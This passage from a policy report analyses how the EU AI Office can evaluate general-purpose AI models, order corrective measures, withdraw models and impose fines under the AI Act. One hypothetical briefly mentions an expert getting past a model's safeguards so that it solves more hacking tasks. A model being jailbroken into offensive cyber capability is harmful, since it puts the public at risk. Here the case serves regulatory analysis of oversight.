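Most recent vacancies are for contract agents, who are temporary Commission staff. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a multiple-choice selection test. They register in a general database and separately tell the Office they are interested. When a post becomes free, the Office searches for the best matches and may invite them to a test or an interview. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it up to six years in total.

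The time limit could later deprive the Office of experienced staff. If the technology specialists recruited in 2024 have contracts of this kind, those still there will have to leave or move to another type of post by about 2030. By then they would be among the few people with several years' experience of supervising model providers.

National governments can also lend staff to the Office. In 2024 the European Commission asked member states to lend 20 experts, but only six of the posts were for technology specialists. Staff lent this way come from public administrations, where few people have experience testing advanced models.

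Transformer reported in 2025 that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. It also reported pressure to balance staff nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this was a political preference rather than a rule. The assistant vacancy supports his view because the European Commission encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, but reserves no posts for them and selects on merit.

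The strict citizenship requirement, however, excludes British and American specialists. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality was "very small". Many of these people move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

### Comparison with Britain's AI Security Institute

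The closest comparison is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Apart from the Office's headcount, the figures below come from Transformer and date from 2025 or earlier.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140, including over 40 in AI Safety (June 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Technical staff | Most of the AI Safety unit | About 90 |
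| Initial funding | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Pay | About $55,000 to $120,000, with low tax | Can exceed normal civil service pay |
| Nationality | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities for many technical roles |
| Access to models | Can require it by law | Depends on agreement with developers |

The institute's lead over the AI Office in testing capacity is larger than the difference in total staff (250 against 140), because much of the Office does unrelated work. The institute has 90 technical staff, three or four times the 20 to 30 people at the Office who could probably test models. It needs fewer lawyers because it does not enforce a law. The funding figures are less useful, since they are not annual budgets and the Office's money also funds its other work.

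Ian Hogarth, the chair, told Transformer that the institute's founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like a start-up inside government. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

The institute also tested Mythos months before ENISA could, although Britain has no law like the AI Act. A developer has reason to cooperate with skilled testers because they may find dangerous flaws its own staff missed. Stronger technical staff could likewise help the AI Office get access to unreleased models, even though it may not have the right to demand that access.

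Developers' own safety teams are harder to compete with. Technical workers at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, over eight times the top of the AI Office's advertised salary range. These teams can also study a model during training, whereas an outside evaluation may last only a few weeks.

### Help from outside the Office

The Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the Office's lead scientific adviser in time for the start of enforcement. Applications for the post had closed more than a year and a half earlier, in December 2024. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* had argued that the EU institutions were unlikely to have a suitable scientist on staff, and the Commission did choose an outsider.

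Abate will advise on testing and evaluating models and on innovation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes his research as covering the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. Verification means proving mathematically that a system will behave as intended, which is not yet possible for a large language model as a whole. But verification researchers are used to stating exactly what a result proves, which should be useful when the Commission has to defend a test in court.

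ENISA also supports DG CONNECT, but its defensive testing of Mythos 5 may not cover what the AI Office needs to know for an enforcement case. Scientists from the Joint Research Centre could presumably join an evaluation as Commission staff, without the procedure for appointing outside experts.

In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for a contract to provide technical assistance on AI safety. This kind of contract suits work the Office can specify in advance, such as building cyberattack tests or estimating how a model's abilities could lead to large-scale harm. It is less suited to an urgent question about a new model, unless the contractor already has the right tests and staff.

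Other governments, such as those of Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States, can share methods with the AI Office through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which the EU also belongs. Christoph reports that the network is developing shared approaches to testing and documentation. A common test would save the Office development time and make results easier to compare. The Commission would still need enough evidence of its own to justify a decision against a provider, especially if a foreign institute had promised the developer that it would keep its full results confidential.

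### The proposal for 160 staff

Pour Demain, a civil society organisation, has recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports that the group considered the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, but does not explain how the group arrived at 160. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech technology site, reports that eight think tanks made the same demand in an open letter.

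If half of the 160 people were technical staff, the EU would have about 80, slightly fewer than the British institute had in August 2025. That seems modest for a body that also has to investigate companies and defend its decisions in court.

Reaching this target would still be difficult. The AI Safety unit would have to grow from about 40 people to 160, or by around 30 a year. The gap would be smaller if staff in Regulation and Compliance who also supervise models were counted. But the whole AI Office grew by only about 55 people in the 18 months to June 2026, from the 85 that German MEP Axel Voss counted in late 2024. At that rate, the Commission would have to assign most new hires to models for several years, while also replacing people who leave.

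Voss wanted faster growth and called for more than 200 people working on the AI Act in 2025. The two enforcement units had about a third of that number in the summer of 2026. According to Uuk, Voss said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was still "not on the level" he would like.

The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it has established the "structures and competencies" needed to use its powers. But the New York Times, as summarised by Uuk, reported that the Office was still building the necessary technical know-how. Both could be right, because sending information requests to dozens of companies takes far less technical capacity than testing their models.

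### The main bottlenecks

Hiring is the most serious constraint, because the other bottlenecks are hard to solve without skilled staff. Higher pay, shorter hiring procedures and longer contracts would all help. Using outside experts can avoid some of the hiring restrictions. The scientific panel, for example, includes people who could not join the Commission's staff because they are not EU citizens. However, Christoph considers the pool of qualified independent evaluators even thinner than the Office's own team. Many of the best candidates have worked for the developers, which can create conflicts of interest.

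The Office also needs its own experts to supervise contractors and check their methods. The Commission cannot outsource its legal decisions, and it has to explain the evidence behind them to the provider and perhaps to a court.

Secure facilities matter most when testers need a model's weights. If the weights stay on the provider's servers, the Commission does not have to protect a copy, but its testers may still produce working cyberattacks or instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The talks over Mythos showed that security concerns can delay access even when a company is willing to give it. A specialist contractor with a secure laboratory could ease this problem.

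Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle. When testers use a provider's API, the model runs on the provider's chips. The Commission would need other chips mainly for open-weight models or if it received a copy of a closed one. Suppose it wanted to fine-tune a model with 200 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, to see whether extra training brought out a dangerous ability. The approximation used earlier for training gives:

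6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^8) = 1.2 × 10^20 operations

A chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 83 hours, and 40 chips would take about two hours. The Office could rent that much computing power cheaply, though repeated experiments and long tests of AI agents would cost more. Choosing whom to rent it from is harder, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run much of the world's cloud computing and also develop models. A model's provider might object if the Commission put the model's weights on a competitor's servers.

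Companies produce new models faster than the Office could test them. If 25 staff each spent 40% of the year testing models, they would provide 120 person-months of work. An evaluation that occupied four people for three months, including preparation and analysis, would take 12 person-months, so the Office could complete ten a year. OpenAI alone produced GPT-5.5 Cyber, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between May and September 2026, a rate of about seven models a year. Two companies working at that pace would produce about 14 models a year, more than the Office could evaluate.

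The Commission therefore has to choose which models to test, though contractors can help it test more. They can prepare tests before a model comes out, run the same tests on each new version and investigate further only where the results have changed. But they can do little to shorten the time the Commission needs to consult the AI Board, draft a decision requesting access and resolve a provider's objections. If those steps take two months, the provider may have replaced the model before testing begins.

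## Corrective measures, binding commitments and withdrawal from the market

Under Article 93, when the Commission finds a problem with a model, it may "request" measures from the provider where this is "necessary and appropriate". It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine, so these requests are orders in practice.

| What the Commission can order | What it needs first |
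|---|---|
| Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | No further condition in the text |
| Measures to mitigate a systemic risk | An evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of such a risk at EU level |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | No further condition in the text |

The provider can normally object beforehand. Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under Article 18, an authority must state its reasons and give the company at least ten working days to comment, unless the matter is too urgent.

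### Orders to comply

If Cedar's provider never published a training summary, it has breached Article 53, and the Commission can order it to publish one. The Commission can also order a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative, as Article 54 requires.

But this kind of order does not cover Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models. Those duties apply "in addition to the obligations listed in Articles 53 and 54", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, so a reference to those two articles is hard to read as including them. Christoph describes the power as if it covered all of a provider's obligations, but the wording is narrower.

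The Commission therefore could not use a compliance order to make Cedar's provider report a serious incident. Oddly, it could order the provider to document its adversarial tests but not to carry them out, because Article 53 covers technical documentation, which must describe how the provider tested an upper-tier model.

The legislators may have expected mitigation orders to be enough for the upper tier. These orders work for a dangerous capability, which an evaluation can detect, but not for an unreported incident, because testing a model does not reveal whether its provider filed a report. For such breaches, the Commission would mostly have to rely on the threat of a fine.

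### Orders to reduce a risk

The Act does not define "serious and substantiated concern". "Serious" presumably refers to the scale of the possible harm and "substantiated" to the evidence for it, while "concern" suggests that the Commission need not prove that the harm will happen.

The concern has to come from an evaluation under Article 92. A qualified alert, an incident report or ENISA's testing of Mythos 5 could lead the Commission to evaluate a model, but none could replace the evaluation. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had evaluated any model, and it cannot order a provider to mitigate a risk until it has done so.

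In the earlier example, Cedar solved 38% of realistic hacking tasks after an expert found a way past its safeguards. If the best freely available model solved only 5%, the Commission would have a good case for an order. The order could require the provider to block the way of wording requests that got past the safeguards, or to offer Cedar's hacking abilities only to security professionals whose identity the provider had checked.

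Alternatively, the Commission could set a target, such as no more than 10 of the 200 tasks after the same amount of effort by testers. Article 93 does not specify which approach to take. A specific measure is easier to check, but the provider's engineers probably know better what will work. A target leaves the choice to them but requires another round of testing.

The Commission can issue a mitigation order based on a model's risk, even if the provider has broken no rule. This might let it act even on Alder, whose provider has until August 2027 to comply with its obligations. The provider would probably argue that the extra time covers mitigation orders too.

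### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Read literally, Article 93 makes it easier for the Commission to recall a model than to order a better filter, because only the order for a filter requires an evaluation first. A provider would argue that the legislators cannot have intended this. The principle of proportionality largely resolves the anomaly, because the Commission would have to explain why a milder measure was not enough, and it would find that hard if it had not tested the model.

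It also makes sense not to require an evaluation in every case, because a provider could otherwise protect its model from restriction by refusing access to it. The Commission's power to restrict models extends beyond Articles 53 and 54. If a provider breached Article 55 by leaving the weights of a dangerous model badly protected, the Commission could restrict the model until the provider fixed its security.

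The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that already use it, or disabling it. The same distinction presumably applies to models. The Act does not define restriction, which could mean limiting a model to certain customers or switching off some of its functions.

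On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that "in extreme cases and where necessary" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to an AFP report quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Regnier added that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order".

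Regnier described what the law allows and did not announce action against any model, so the article's headline slightly overstates the remarks by calling them a threat to recall models. Still, Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and points out that the Commission had not previously raised recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents.

### Binding commitments

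A provider can try to avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Only providers of systemic-risk models can use this procedure, and only for measures that mitigate a systemic risk, so it could not be used to settle a dispute over a missing training summary.

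Christoph compares the procedure to the one in EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without the Commission formally finding an infringement. Both sides save time, and the company avoids a decision that others could cite against it in court.

The AI Act's procedure for commitments has fewer safeguards than the one in EU competition law. In competition cases, the Commission must publish a summary of the proposed commitments and give outsiders at least a month to comment. Article 93 has no such step, so the companies that build on a model might learn of the commitments only afterwards. The Commission can also fine a company for breaking a commitment in a competition case, but Article 101 does not list broken commitments among the grounds for a fine.

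Much therefore depends on which commitments the Commission accepts. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation. For example, a promise by Cedar's provider to "strengthen safeguards" would be nearly useless. The Commission could much more easily enforce a promise to keep Cedar below 10 of the 200 tasks, let an outside evaluator check this every three months and apply the same limit to Cedar's successors. Including successors matters because the provider might replace Cedar within months.

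#### Reopening a case

Article 93 does not cover what happens if a provider breaks its commitments. The European Commission's procedural regulation lets it reopen closed fining proceedings if:

- the measures it requested turn out to be ineffective;
- the provider does not respect its binding commitments;
- the decision to close the case relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risks from the model change significantly.

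These grounds for reopening a case are only examples. The draft would have allowed reopening "at any time", according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). CCIA Europe, a trade association, objected in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that companies would never be certain a case was over, and asked for reopening only on significant new evidence. The Commission deleted "at any time" but kept the list open-ended, so the change may make little difference.

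By contrast, the rules the AI Omnibus added for AI systems, reproduced in *Article 75b Commitments*, let the Office reopen a case only if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision relied on bad information. They also require the Office to give reasons when it rejects commitments as inadequate, which Article 93 does not.

The procedural regulation also leaves a gap because it provides for reopening fining proceedings, but a provider can offer commitments before any such proceedings exist. If Cedar's provider did so and then broke its commitments, the Commission would have to open proceedings for the first time, and the provider might object that the Commission had already declared the matter closed. That objection seems weak when the provider itself broke the commitments, but the Commission could prevent it by stating in its decision what happens after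 a breach.

### Interim measures

An evaluation could take months, and a dangerous model could do serious harm in that time. Article 5(3) of the European Commission's procedural regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must establish two things:

- The matter is urgent because there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.
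- There is a prima facie infringement, meaning that at first sight the provider appears to have broken the Act.

The apparent infringement can concern any part of the Act, including Article 55. Suppose someone publishes a method for using a model to shut down hospital networks, and the provider cannot produce a risk assessment. The Commission could order the provider to suspend the model without first testing it or finishing an investigation. The regulation sets no maximum duration for such an order.

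Competition law has a stricter test, under which the Commission must show a risk of harm that is both serious and irreparable, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*. In the Meta case it discusses, the Commission opened its investigation in December 2025, signalled in February that it might impose interim measures, and adopted them on 9 June 2026. Six months would be far too slow for the hospital example. Meta then had five days to restore free access to WhatsApp for competing AI assistants, and announced an appeal, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*.

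#### Whether the AI Act allows them

The Commission based the procedural regulation on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which let it adopt detailed rules on evaluations and on fining proceedings. Neither article mentions interim measures, and the regulation's recitals do not explain where the power to adopt them comes from.

CCIA Europe argued that the power to order interim measures exceeds the AI Act, which provides for them only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot add to the law it implements. It wanted the Commission to delete the provision, or at least to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk and guarantee companies a hearing. The request for a hearing is less convincing because Article 94 already gives providers that right, although in urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards.

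Uuk supported the provision, citing the precautionary principle and how quickly a faulty model can affect the companies and people who use it. These are good reasons for having the power, but they do not show that the Act grants it.

The Commission has a better argument from case law. In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases although the regulation then in force did not mention them. The Court inferred this from the Commission's power to order companies to end an infringement. The Commission could likewise infer a power to suspend a model from its power under Article 93 to restrict one. However, the EU's legislators expressly included interim measures in the Digital Services Act in 2022 but not for models in the AI Act two years later, which suggests that they left them out deliberately.

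CCIA Europe's objection is strong if Article 5(3) creates a new power. But the Commission could largely avoid the dispute by basing an urgent restriction on Article 93 itself, which does not require even a prima facie infringement. The order would also be easier to enforce, because Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures.

Article 93 would also help once fining proceedings have begun, whereas Article 5(3) applies only "before opening proceedings". Uuk called this limit arbitrary because an investigation may take a long time and the danger may emerge halfway through, but the Commission did not remove it.

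### What withdrawal would mean in practice

#### Models that run on the provider's servers

A provider can withdraw a hosted model from the EU by blocking requests sent to it from there. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after the US order of June 2026 (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*), which showed how quickly a hosted model can become unavailable.

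An EU order would be less likely than the American one to lead to a worldwide shutdown. A provider can usually tell a user's country from their internet connection, but not their citizenship, on which the American order depended. Some Europeans would get round the block by disguising their location. A more serious weakness is that the provider could release a slightly modified model under a new name, so the order would have to cover close variants.

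The Commission would also have to treat comparable models alike. Euronews reported that Regnier responded to the American order by saying such measures "should not be discriminatory". An American company could cite this statement if the Commission restricted its model but left an equally risky European one on sale.

#### Models built into other companies' products

If the Commission ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, the Lisbon start-up's legal research tool would stop working unless it could switch to another model. The start-up would have done nothing wrong, but it would have no right to be heard under Article 94, which gives that right to the model's provider. CCIA Europe cited the effect on downstream products in objecting to interim measures, and PPC Land gave the example of advertising campaigns that depend on another company's model.

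The Commission could reduce the damage by allowing a transition period or restricting only the dangerous functions. Cornelißen advises companies to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate business risk, write their software so they can switch models easily, and test a second provider or a self-hosted model.

Some customers run a licensed copy of a model on their own computers. Ending access through the provider's servers would not affect these customers, so the provider would have to recall the copies, which its contracts might not allow.

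Under the European Commission's text of Article 75, the Office can withdraw or recall an AI system that it supervises, after notifying the national authorities concerned. If the danger comes from the provider's own product, such as a chatbot, the Office may therefore be able to take that product off the market while other companies continue to use the underlying model.

#### Models with public weights

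Giving away a model's weights can count as making the model available on the market, under the definition in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. The Commission can therefore order a developer to take down its download page, but this does not affect the copies people already have.

Many open-source licences are irrevocable, so the developer often cannot legally demand that users delete their copies. It usually has no technical means of disabling them either. Article 93 also applies only to providers. A platform that hosts someone else's copy is not normally the model's provider, so the Commission would have to ask it to cooperate or find a basis in another law. Mitigation orders have the same weakness, because the developer can publish a safer version but users can keep the dangerous one or remove the safeguards from the new one.

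CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could be "technically unworkable" for open-source models. The European Parliament and Council recognised a similar problem in the AI Omnibus. In a recital on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, they wrote that corrective measures have to be reasonable given how the provider released the system, "such as open-source releases". The recital does not apply to orders under Article 93, but a developer could cite it to argue that the Commission should not demand measures the developer cannot carry out.

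Taking down the official copy would still reduce the number of people who find the model and make companies reluctant to build products on it. But for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a few remaining copies might be enough to cause the harm. The Commission would need to act before the weights became public, which is when the research exemption makes its powers least certain.

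## Fines and the rights of the accused company

A fine punishes a provider for past conduct, unlike an order under Article 93, which changes what the provider does next. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to answer the Commission's requests and carry out its orders. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not fined any model provider. Stanciuc reports that the Commission was preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. Those proceedings would be the first test of these rules.

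### Grounds for a fine

Under the European Commission's text of Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently:

- infringed "the relevant provisions" of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93;
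- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The relevant provisions include Article 55, so the Commission can fine a provider for not reporting a serious incident even if it cannot order the provider to report it.

The Act does not define intent or negligence. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, a 2023 data protection case, the Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not realise it was breaking the rules. The authority need not show that senior managers knew about the conduct. If the Court applies the same standard to the AI Act, a provider could not excuse a missing training summary by saying its lawyers had overlooked Article 53.

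A provider that misread an unclear rule would have a better defence. Alder's provider, for example, might have believed that Alder 1.5 counted as the same model as Alder and so did not have to comply until August 2027. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises companies to document why they think a model does or does not yet fall under the rules. An analysis written before any investigation began would help show that the company had taken reasonable care.

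### The maximum fine

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €0.3 million | €15 million | 150% |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
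| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The maximum fine is therefore largest relative to turnover for small developers. Article 99, which covers penalties for AI systems, limits fines for small companies to the lower of its two maximums. The AI Omnibus extended this protection to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. Article 101 has no such rule, so a developer with an annual turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined one and a half times that amount. The principle of proportionality should prevent this in practice.

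The same maximum applies to all four grounds. Christoph mistakenly gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for ignoring information requests or denying access to a model. Those figures almost certainly come from Article 99, which applies them to supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to public authorities (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025).

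The difference matters to companies that the AI Office supervises under both sets of rules. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine for a misleading answer would be €200 million if the answer concerned its chatbot and €600 million if it concerned the model inside the chatbot.

#### Whose turnover, and in which year

Article 101 does not specify which year the "preceding" one is. In competition cases, it is the year before the Commission's decision. If the same applies to model providers, the maximum fine for a growing company rises the longer its case lasts. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion in 2026 and €40 billion in 2028 could face a fine of up to €600 million if the Commission decided in 2027, but up to €1.2 billion if it decided in 2029.

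It is also unclear whether the Commission can count the turnover of the provider's whole corporate group. Christoph assumes that it can, and calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a fine of more than €9 billion. The Court of Justice has counted group turnover in data protection cases using the concept of an "undertaking", which can include a parent and its subsidiaries. Article 99 uses that word in its rules on fines for AI systems, but Article 101 refers only to providers. A company might therefore argue that only the turnover of the subsidiary that released the model counts. The Commission would have good reason to resist this argument, because a large group could otherwise reduce its potential fine by releasing models through a small subsidiary.

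Article 101 does not make clear whether the 3% limit applies to each infringement separately or to several together, for example when a provider neglects its risk assessment and then lies about it in response to a request for information. In competition law, the limit on fines applies to each infringement separately.

### Setting the amount

When setting a fine up to the maximum, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. The fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

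Neither Article 101 nor the procedural regulation provides a formula for applying these factors. In competition cases, the Commission's guidelines start from a share of the sales affected by the infringement and multiply it by the number of years the infringement lasted. This method would work badly for many breaches of Chapter V. The harm from an unreported incident, for example, has little to do with how much money the model earned.

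Suppose Cedar's provider has a turnover of €2 billion, so its maximum fine is €60 million. If it published its training summary three months late, rights holders would lose some time but could then use the information. If it hid tests showing that Cedar could carry out cyberattacks, the Commission might miss its chance to prevent serious harm. The Commission could justify a much larger fine for hiding the tests, even if it discovered them within a month.

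Conduct that breaches the AI Act may also break other laws. In a recital of the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council ask authorities to take account of final fines already imposed on a provider for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate. The recital mainly concerns AI systems that also fall under the Digital Services Act, but the principle of proportionality would support the same approach for general-purpose AI models.

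### From opening to preliminary findings

Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, a case that can end in a fine starts when the Commission formally initiates proceedings. The regulation does not require a particular level of suspicion, oblige the Commission to announce the opening, or set a deadline for finishing. The Commission can request documents and test models before it opens proceedings, so it may already have most of its evidence by then.

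If the Commission intends to fine a provider after investigating, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. Article 101 does not specify what these must contain. In competition cases, the equivalent document must set out the main facts and legal arguments, and the Commission cannot base its decision on objections the company had no chance to answer. The same should apply under the AI Act, because the right to be heard is part of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

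#### The reply

The provider gets at least 21 days to reply in writing to the Commission's findings. The period begins on the next working day, so if the Commission sent its findings on Monday 1 March 2027, the earliest deadline would be 22 March. The provider can ask for more time, as it can with an information request. The Commission does not have to consider anything that arrives late.

The March 2026 draft set a minimum of 14 days, as PPC Land reported. CCIA Europe wanted at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, which it said would match competition law. The final minimum is three weeks, one week less than CCIA Europe wanted for ordinary cases. In complex cases, the provider gets more time only if the Commission sets a longer deadline or agrees to an extension.

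The reply may be no longer than 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or roughly 40,000 words of English in total. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they contain only supporting evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The provider can attach thousands of test transcripts, but its explanation of what they prove has to fit within the 50 pages. CCIA Europe asked for waivers in complex technical cases, but the final text does not provide for any.

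Evidence in a language that is not an official EU language needs a faithful translation. This hardly affects American companies, because English is still an official language. A Chinese developer might have to translate many engineering records within the same 21 days, although it could start before the findings arrived on the documents it expected to need.

The regulation also requires the information in a reply to be "correct, complete and not misleading". Forbidding a company to lie in its defence is reasonable, but "complete" is harder to interpret. Read strictly, it could oblige the company to volunteer evidence against itself. That would conflict with the limits the EU courts have placed on making companies admit infringements, so the word probably means only that the company must not quote its evidence selectively.

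The regulation does not give the provider an oral hearing. In competition cases a company can ask for one, and an independent hearing officer runs it. An oral hearing could be useful in a dispute over a model because the provider's engineers could answer the Commission's technical questions directly.

### Access to the evidence

The provider can ask to see the Commission's file, but only after it has received the preliminary findings. What it can see depends on who is looking:

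| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The provider and its employees | All documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts blacked out |
| Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts | Normally all documents in the file, without redactions |
| Nobody on the provider's side | Internal documents and correspondence of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel and national authorities |

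The provider must give the Commission the names of its outside advisers in advance. The advisers may not pass on what they read, and the Commission can make them read some or all of it at its own premises. If an adviser takes a job with the provider or a competitor during the investigation or the following three years, both the adviser and the provider must tell the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers if the harm to the document's owner would outweigh the benefit to the defence.

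This arrangement protects secrets, but it prevents the people who understand the model best from seeing all the evidence. Suppose the Commission argues that Cedar is unusually dangerous because a competitor's model solved far fewer hacking tasks. The competitor's test report is confidential, so Cedar's engineers see a redacted version. The provider's outside expert reads the full report and sees that the competitor's testers allowed only 30 minutes per task, while Cedar had four hours. The expert cannot ask Cedar's engineers how much that affected the results without revealing the contents of the report.

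The outside advisers have one week from gaining access to ask for a version they can show the provider. The Commission can agree only in exceptional cases where this is "indispensable" to the right to be heard. It can also give access to additional outside advisers on the same condition, which would help if the first team lacked the right technical knowledge.

A provider might also never see a qualified alert that led to its case, because the scientific panel's internal documents are not part of the file. The Commission can still disclose these documents when it needs them to prove an infringement.

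#### Business secrets and complainants

The Commission can require companies that supply documents to identify their business secrets, justify each confidentiality claim, provide a redacted version and describe what they removed. If a company does not respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

The Commission can decide to disclose information despite a company's confidentiality claim, either because it does not consider the information secret or because an overriding interest justifies disclosure. The company then has one week to object. If it does, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision, but must wait at least a week after notifying the company before disclosing anything. That leaves just enough time to ask a court for an urgent suspension. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to extend the one-week deadline for objecting when many documents were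 in dispute. The final regulation allows extensions of time limits that the Commission sets, but it is doubtful whether that includes a limit written into the regulation itself.

CCIA Europe complained mainly that the draft gave outsiders too much access to sensitive files, including source code, and it wanted disclosure on a need-to-know basis. BSA also called for strong safeguards for confidentiality and due process. Confidentiality and due process can conflict, because narrower access would protect a company whose secrets were in a competitor's case file but weaken that company's defence if it were accused itself.

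Uuk warned that a downstream start-up that complains about its supplier could face higher prices, worse access to the model or the end of its service. He proposed that the Commission keep complainants' identities confidential by default and disclose them only in a reasoned decision. The final text contains no such rule. A complainant could still argue that its identity is "other confidential information", which the regulation protects, but the Commission would decide whether to accept that argument.

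### Closing the case or imposing a fine

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, the provider can comment before the closure. CCIA Europe objected to this step, but it only lets the provider point out a mistake, not block the closure.

Article 101 requires the Commission to tell the AI Board about fines "as appropriate". Neither it nor the procedural regulation requires the Commission to publish a fining decision, but the Omnibus does require the AI Office to publish its decisions about AI systems, including the companies' names and the penalties. The Commission would probably not keep a large fine secret, since publicity helps deter other companies, but it could publish a short press release without its reasoning. Other providers would then learn little about what the Commission considers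 adequate testing or a sufficiently detailed summary.

Uuk asked for a formal way for researchers and civil society organisations to submit evidence during proceedings, but the Commission did not add one. These groups can still write to the AI Office, but they have no right to see the preliminary findings or receive a response.

### Review by the EU courts

The provider can challenge a fine in the EU's General Court within about two months, and either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101 gives the courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, so they can cancel, reduce or increase it, though they have rarely increased fines in competition cases.

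The Commission investigates the company, accuses it and decides the penalty, a combination that would be much harder to defend without full court review of the fine. In *Menarini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar arrangement in Italian competition law because the company could challenge the fine in courts with full power to review it.

The courts have less power over orders under Article 93. They can annul an unlawful order to restrict a model, but they cannot replace it with a milder one.

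Challenging a fine in court does not automatically suspend the duty to pay it. In competition cases, the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment while the case is pending, and it could do the same for model providers.

### Limitation periods

The Commission has five years from the end of the infringement to impose a fine. Any step it takes to investigate the conduct restarts this period, including information requests and invitations to a structured dialogue. The procedural regulation also lists requests for access to a model and the opening of proceedings. The ten-year maximum normally applies however often the period restarts.

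Suppose Cedar's provider protects the model's weights badly until January 2027 and then corrects the problem. The Commission investigates slowly:

| Date | Event | Last month for a fine |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The provider fixes its security | January 2032 |
| June 2028 | The Commission requests security logs | June 2033 |
| March 2031 | The Commission requests access to Cedar | March 2036 |
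| October 2034 | The Commission opens proceedings | January 2037 |

The last step would have moved the deadline to October 2039, but the ten-year maximum ends in January 2037. Only a court case can extend that maximum. If the Commission fined the provider in January 2036 and the provider's challenge was pending for two years, the maximum would move to January 2039. If the court annulled the original decision because of a procedural error, the Commission could adopt a corrected one before that date.

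CCIA Europe wanted only the listed steps to affect the period, and wanted each step to pause it rather than restart it. Uuk supported the Commission's version, which he considered consistent with competition law and the EU's other digital laws. Complex investigations take time, but a provider may find it hard to defend itself in 2036 against a claim about its security in 2026, because some of the engineers involved will have left and some logs will be gone.

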